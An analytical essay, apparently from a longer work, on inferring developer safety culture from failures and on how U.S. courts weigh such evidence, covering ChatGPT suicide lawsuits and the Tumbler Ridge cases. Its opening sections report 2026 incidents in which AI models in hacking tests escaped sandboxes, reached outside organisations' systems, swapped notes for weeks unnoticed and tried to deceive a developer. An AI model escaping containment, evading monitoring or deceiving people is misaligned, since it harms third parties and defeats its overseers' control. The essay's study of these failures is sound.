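People also reason backwards, from a failure to the kind of company that produced it. The incidents of 2026 are the most important test of this inference. In several, AI models that were supposed to be taking part in hacking tests got into outside organisations' real computer systems.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It announced on 30 July that three of its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Meta disclosed a similar case. Britain's AI Security Institute said that an Anthropic model it was testing had tried to deceive a real software developer.

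A coalition of 15 states quickly criticized OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure that its products were safe (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Inability would mean that OpenAI lacked the competence to contain its models, while unwillingness is close to the claim that it subordinated safety to commercial pressure. The break-in is evidence that at least one of these accusations is true, but it can't show which.

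Anthropic has a much better reputation for caution than OpenAI, and the British institute is part of a government and has no product to sell. If all of them had incidents within a few months, carelessness at one company is not a very good explanation. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI has a weak safety culture, and that a developer with a weak culture had a 70% chance of such an incident in 2026. If a developer with a strong culture had only a 5% chance, the outsider should raise the 30% estimate to 86% after the incident. The other disclosures make a higher chance, such as 50%, easier to believe, and in that case the estimate should rise only to about 38%.

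This argument has two limits. First, Anthropic's reputation may be undeserved, in which case its incidents are evidence about Anthropic and not a reason to excuse OpenAI. Second, if every developer is under the same pressure, we would expect similar failures. Toner, the former OpenAI director, said in a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer that she thought both companies' incidents happened because the companies were moving too fast to do things well. Comparing the two can't refute her, because neither was moving slowly. The British incident counts slightly against her explanation, but a company under commercial pressure had trained the model involved.

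Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta's incident involved the same contractor and the same kind of error. One supplier's mistake therefore accounts for much of both incidents, so they are not independent signs of bad culture. Anthropic still had to explain why that mistake was enough to cause a failure. It conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", and said it had since set up a process for verifying that a test environment is sealed. By its own account, then, Anthropic had lacked the important check rather than dropped it. The company may have been in too much of a hurry to build one, or may not have realized it was necessary.

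OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly sealed environment by using a previously unknown flaw, which is easier to excuse than leaving the connection open. OpenAI's handling of the escapes is harder to excuse. Staff discovered one escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the models got out again two days later, and OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

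The relevant check for the second escape is monitoring, which employees had reportedly warned about in e-mails. Better monitoring would quite likely have caught the escape, because the models had been exchanging notes for weeks. A company that misses a danger nobody has raised may only lack foresight, but OpenAI had the employees' warnings and a recent escape to learn from. The case against OpenAI is therefore stronger than the case against Anthropic because of the warnings and the repetition, not because a model broke into another company's systems.

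Incident counts are also misleading because a developer that looks harder finds more incidents. Anthropic did not notice its own until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. OpenAI was later spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its models' past activity, according to Bot Mutiny, and continued to notify organisations that its agents had reached their systems. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none or may not have checked.

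Sycophancy in a chatbot is weak evidence that its maker neglected safety, because a company can test for it, publish the results and still have the problem. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy years before OpenAI did. Yet in 2026 it reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of the conversations about spirituality it examined and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by Willison. Those were the two worst subjects, and the figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's scores.

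### The argument from precaution

If the standard of evidence is tracing a failure back to a decision, it can be met only after something has failed. Many people who worry about AI think this is the wrong standard, because the harm they fear most is a catastrophe that nobody could investigate afterwards. Robinson makes a version of this argument in his essay about leaving OpenAI, writing that the scale of the company's failures "is growing as systems get more capable" and that AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error.

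The objection is right that a model can be worth delaying even if nobody has proved it dangerous or thinks danger is likely. Suppose a month's delay would cost $100 million and the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000.

The size of a possible harm affects how much evidence we should require before acting, but not how strong the evidence is. A 2% chance that a company skipped an important test is still 2% if the test was for biological weapons. That may be enough to justify an inspection, but not to justify saying that the company skipped the test. Raising the probability because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice, since they already reduce the evidence needed to act.

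When OpenAI released GPT-5, it wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would apply stricter safeguards anyway as a precaution. The company acted on weak evidence without overstating it.

OpenAI could have handled the April update the same way. The testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" was weak evidence that it was harmful, but OpenAI would have lost very little by waiting a week to find out what they had noticed. The company has since promised to block launches when such impressions point to problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials look good. If it keeps that promise, it will sometimes delay an update that was fine.

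Regulators also can't work out what to fix from precaution alone. A regulator who is unsure why the models escaped can reasonably demand sealed test environments and constant monitoring from every developer, since those measures help whatever the cause was. Replacing a company's leaders, or separating its safety staff from its product teams, helps only if commercial pressure caused the failure. If a contractor's mistake caused it, the same mistake could happen again under new leaders.

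## What courts require

A family that sues for damages has to prove what happened, while a state can demand precautions against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. How much of the accusation the family must prove depends on the legal claim. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Must commercial pressure be the reason? |
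|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product's design was defective and caused the harm | No |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or could have known about, and this caused the harm | No |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, behaved unreasonably and so caused the harm | No |
| Consumer deception (in a state's lawsuit) | The company misled consumers | Usually not |
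| Punitive damages in California | Malice, oppression or fraud, on top of a claim that allows such damages | No, but motive often matters |
| Directors' failure of oversight | The directors failed in bad faith to monitor a central risk | No |

None of these cases strictly requires proof of the fourth premise, that commercial pressure was the reason. A company can therefore lose any of them without having put money ahead of safety, and can win even if it did, provided nobody was harmed or something else caused the harm.

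A verdict can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because courts generally apply the standard of proof to each part of a claim separately. Suppose jurors think it 60% likely that a chatbot's design was defective and 60% likely that such a defect would have caused the death. The family wins on both points, although the probability that both are true is only 36%.

Motive is mostly irrelevant in a design-defect case because a design can be dangerous whatever the developer's reasons for choosing it. California has two tests for a defect, and Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over ChatGPT, invokes both. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

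In a negligence case, jurors compare the company's conduct with that of a reasonably careful company. Warnings from staff are relevant because they show what the company knew. The executives' reason for failing to act on a clear warning matters less, since the failure may be unreasonable whether they were pursuing revenue or hadn't read the warning.

Motive and culture matter most for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. California requires "clear and convincing" proof of malice, oppression or fraud, which means that the jury must find it highly probable. Malice includes intending to injure someone, but also despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Evidence that executives wanted to beat a rival can help to explain why they would knowingly accept a danger. But a company pays only if an officer, director or senior manager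 was responsible for the misconduct or approved it, so a worried engineer's knowledge isn't enough. (The jury that punished Ford over the Pinto applied a lower standard of proof, which California raised in 1987.)

### What a jury may hear

Much of what critics quote about OpenAI might never reach a jury. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. Judges usually exclude it because the other side can't question the speaker. The remark that OpenAI planned its launch party before it knew whether GPT-4o was safe has two layers of hearsay, since an anonymous employee told the Washington Post, which then reported it. A plaintiff would probably have to find the employee and call them as a witness.

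Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what it is used to prove. An engineer's e-mail complaining that a test is too short is hearsay if a lawyer uses it to prove that the test was too short, but not if the lawyer uses it only to prove that the manager who received it had notice of the problem.

A company usually can't use the hearsay rule to keep out its own statements. Altman is a defendant in Raine, so the family can use what he wrote or said against him. For other employees, federal courts generally treat what they say about their work while employed there as the company's own statement. California's state courts ask whether the person had authority to speak for the company, which usually means someone senior. Leike posted his criticism the day after his last day at OpenAI, so it would probably fail both tests. He could still testify, and OpenAI's lawyers could then question him about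 what he meant by "shiny products".

Judges can also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Testimony that Altman misled his directors in 2023 might make jurors dislike him without helping them decide why a chatbot answered a teenager as it did. A related rule forbids using someone's character to prove that they acted the same way on a particular occasion. A lawyer may not argue that OpenAI rushes everything and therefore rushed this model. But the lawyer might be allowed to show that OpenAI had seen the same fault in an earlier model, as evidence of what the company knew.

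Courts usually don't allow a company's safety fixes after an injury as evidence of negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Federal courts also exclude them as proof that a product was defective, but California's courts allow them in strict-liability cases. Raine is in a California court, so the jury might hear about the parental controls that OpenAI announced after the family sued, with an instruction to consider them for the strict-liability claims but not for negligence. The rule applies less clearly to admissions. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and the family's lawyers will try to use that statement.

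### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. It was the first lawsuit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

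The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam, encouraged him to hide his distress from his family and offered to draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. The chat logs could prove much of this, unlike the allegations about OpenAI's decisions. The Raines claim personal knowledge only of their own acts and experiences, and allege the rest "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but don't know it first-hand. No court has found any of the allegations to be true.

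Edelson PC argues that commercial pressure at OpenAI led to Adam's death. According to the firm, Altman learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024, so he moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May, cut months of planned safety tests to a week and personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The firm says the launch set off an "immediate exodus" of safety researchers, including Sutskever and Leike. Adam died eleven months later, and its lawyers call his death the "inevitable result" of putting market dominance ahead of users' safety.

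Several parts of this chain are weaker than they look. The Washington Post's sources attributed the launch date to OpenAI's leaders, not to Altman personally. The lawyers quote William Saunders on rushed safety work as if he were describing the GPT-4o launch, but he left OpenAI in February 2024, before that launch. They write that every director who dismissed Altman was forced out, although D'Angelo stayed on the board. Sutskever resigned the day after the launch, but that doesn't show he resigned because of it, particularly as he had voted to remove Altman six months earlier.

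Resignations are at most evidence of what kind of company OpenAI was, and they could not have caused the death. A jury would need a link between a decision at OpenAI and what ChatGPT told Adam, and the amended complaint offers two.

### The week of tests and the Model Spec

The shortened testing is the weaker link, because the tests that OpenAI compressed into a week did not cover conversations about self-harm.

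The lawyers have a better argument about tests of longer conversations. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives GPT-4o a perfect score on self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% when they held a longer conversation. The lawyers infer that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. If they are right, a longer test period would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test longer conversations, and it apparently had no such test. Lacking one could support a claim of negligence, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI dropped a safety measure.

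The second link is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This is much closer to the death, because the rules covered conversations about self-harm and OpenAI changed them before most of Adam's conversations took place. The lawyers describe three stages:

| Date | What OpenAI's rules told ChatGPT to do |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
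| 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025, two months before Adam's death | Treat self-harm as a risky situation that needs extra care, no longer as disallowed content |

If the lawyers describe these changes correctly, the changes are good evidence for the third premise, that the company dropped or weakened a safety measure. But the old rule may have been narrower than the lawyers suggest. They describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, while the text they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A boy who writes that life feels meaningless isn't obviously asking for such content. The lawyers also write in one place that the new Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and in another that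 it abolished the rule requiring refusals. Both can be true only if the rules treat asking for instructions differently from talking about suicidal feelings, which is probably how OpenAI would read them.

The newer rules still forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable self-harm. *News Alert* (2025), apparently a press sheet from the family's side, states that OpenAI downgraded this prohibition in February 2025, but in the February version quoted in the amended complaint, ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If the conversations went as the family alleges, ChatGPT broke the new rules as well as the old ones. In that case, the cause might be that OpenAI failed to make the model follow the rules, not that it changed them. The lawyers answer that a model told never to quit such a conversation was bound to end up breaking the rule on self-harm.

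The timing is some evidence that the February change played a part. According to the press sheet, self-harm language appeared in 1.6% of Adam's chats in January, 11% in March and 17% in April, while the number of chats per day also rose. But a teenager whose depression was getting worse might show the same pattern under any rules, and the lawyers themselves allege that ChatGPT was already discussing methods with him in January. OpenAI could test whether the change mattered by comparing how ChatGPT answered many suicidal users just before and just after 12 February. The flattering update of April 2025 played no part, because Adam died two weeks before it.

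The family's lawyers say OpenAI changed the rules to keep users engaged, and point out that ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics. The comparison is imperfect because refusing to print a song hurts nobody, while a person in crisis who reads "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and give up on finding help. OpenAI may have thought that a sympathetic reply with a crisis number was safer. The clinicians whose advice the lawyers cite wanted something in between, an immediate message that ChatGPT is not human and that the user should contact a trusted person or a crisis line. OpenAI's internal messages about drafting the Model Spec in spring 2024 would help to settle why the rules changed. If the drafters consulted psychiatrists about refusals, the change was probably an attempt at better care, but if they discussed the length of conversations, the family's explanation becomes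 much more likely.

### From recklessness to intent

The original complaint was mainly about rushing GPT-4o to market. According to the press sheet, the discovery of the rule changes shifts the legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

The amended complaint is more modest. It still bases malice on "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users, which falls short of an intention to hurt them. "Intentional" can mean that OpenAI chose to change a rule, that it knew the change would endanger people like Adam, or that it wanted to harm them, which hardly anyone believes. The rule changes prove only that OpenAI chose to make them. For punitive damages, the family would need strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, such as a warning to a senior executive that suicidal users would be less safe under the new rules.

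OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, that he had been suicidal long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The amended complaint partly supports the second point, since it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But under California law, a defect only has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause. The number of times ChatGPT recommended help also doesn't show what effect its other messages had.

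OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. If the court agrees, the strict-liability design-defect claims would fail and the family would depend more on negligence, which would make OpenAI's conduct, including its testing and handling of warnings, more important at trial.

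Raine is now one of the coordinated *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. There were 12 cases in June, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and 33 by 1 December. No verdict in Raine appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

News of earlier rulings can sound like a finding against the company. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports a ruling that only let a federal lawsuit continue alongside a similar one in state court. When judges refuse to dismiss a case, they have usually assumed, for the purpose of that decision, that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and concluded that those allegations would amount to a valid claim.

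### One set of quotations in many lawsuits

Each of the 33 cases can be a separate source about harm, because each involves different people and conversations, but together they are not 33 separate sources about what OpenAI's executives did. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes another of the lawsuits, where the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin also blames GPT-4o for a suicide. His chat logs would be new evidence, but repeating the Washington Post's account of the launch would add none.

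The same material appears in several lawsuits. Leike posted his complaint about computing power in May 2024, and the Raines' lawyers quoted it in 2025 beside his remark about "shiny products". In October 2026 the broken pledge behind that complaint appeared again in lawsuits by eight states, along with whistleblowers' warnings and the charge of insufficient testing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states share lawyers and that their filings contain large identical passages.

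The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October. Florida had sued in June. The eight mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable, especially to parents, when it was not. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitation of human feeling to make users dependent. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI has said that its protections for young users lead the industry.

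The main claim doesn't require proof of motive. If OpenAI misled parents by telling them that ChatGPT was suitable for 13-year-olds, it generally doesn't matter whether the company said so to win customers or because its testing was poor. The same is true of collecting a child's data without legally required consent. State laws vary, though, and under some of them it matters what the company knew, or wilful violations carry higher penalties. OpenAI's intent matters more for the allegation about making users dependent.

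Murati's reported remark that the pledge of 20% of computing power had never been realistic weakens the subordination claim, but it strengthens the claim of deception in these cases, because a company misleads people when it makes a promise it doesn't expect to keep. The states would still have to persuade a court that such a promise mattered to ordinary consumers, few of whom had probably heard of it.

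### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. OpenAI did not tell the police about the first account, and Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" for not doing so, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports.

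Seven families sued OpenAI in April. They allege that the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent in not reporting it (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs followed, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*), and the province of British Columbia sued in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

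Unlike most accusations against AI developers, these cases concern a specific decision with an approximate date. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated the account and that some wanted the company to alert the Canadian police. If the report is right, OpenAI can't claim that nobody considered it. OpenAI said that the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious harm.

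Whether commercial pressure influenced the decision is disputed. A company planning a stock-market listing might not want the public to learn how often its users discuss violence, or might fear losing customers who expect privacy. But a charity with the same users would also have to consider their privacy, and a low threshold for reporting could send armed police to the homes of teenagers who were writing fiction. Suppose there was a 50% chance that executives would decide against a report if revenue was their main concern, and a 40% chance if they were sincerely applying a strict rule. The decision would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in favor of the commercial explanation. Messages about publicity or the listing would be much better evidence of motive, as would a similar case in which OpenAI did call the police although the threat was no more imminent.

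The families can win without any such message, because negligence doesn't require a commercial motive. They must first show that OpenAI had a duty to warn someone. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the state's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect that person. OpenAI argued in a motion filed on 7 December that it has no comparable duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). In September, it had argued that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If a judge decides that there was no duty, this part of the case will fail even if the employees were right to object.

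Causation is also difficult to prove, because about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. If there was a 60% chance that the police would have acted on a report, and a 50% chance that their action would have prevented the attack, a report would have had a 30% chance of saving the victims. Many people would consider that an excellent reason to make a report, but it would not show that the lack of one more likely than not caused the deaths.

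The families also blame ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Mother Jones reported that it had advised her on how to get around its safeguards. Both could be true, and the public should soon be able to check, because Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December to keep the conversations secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. The logs will be good evidence of how the product behaved, but evidence of why executives decided against calling the police can come only from the company's internal records and the people involved.

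### What directors have to do

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for failing to oversee safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and the leading Delaware case on this duty is Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). In 2015, listeria in products from the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder sued on the company's behalf, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure for hearing about serious problems. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream.

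The shareholder obtained the board's minutes before suing, and they contained no sign that the directors had discussed the contamination. Minutes are supposed to record what a board discusses, so the omission was strong evidence that the directors had not discussed it.

In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The judge let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against the directors, who allegedly had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Blue Bell's case also ended in a settlement, so neither court found that the directors had broken their duty.

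Shareholders have to prove that directors acted in bad faith, which is much harder than proving that the board made a mistake, but they don't have to prove that the directors wanted to save money. They can show that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for learning about the central risk, or that they had one and knowingly ignored what they learned from it. OpenAI's old board learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, which suggests that its system was poor. But that board ran a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to bring such a case, and Altman's lack of candour may explain some of what the directors didn't know.

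OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee, so a shareholder would struggle to argue that nobody on the board is responsible for safety. The shareholder would more likely have to show that directors disregarded particular warnings. The e-mails in which employees worried about the monitoring of new models would help only if someone had passed those concerns on to the board.
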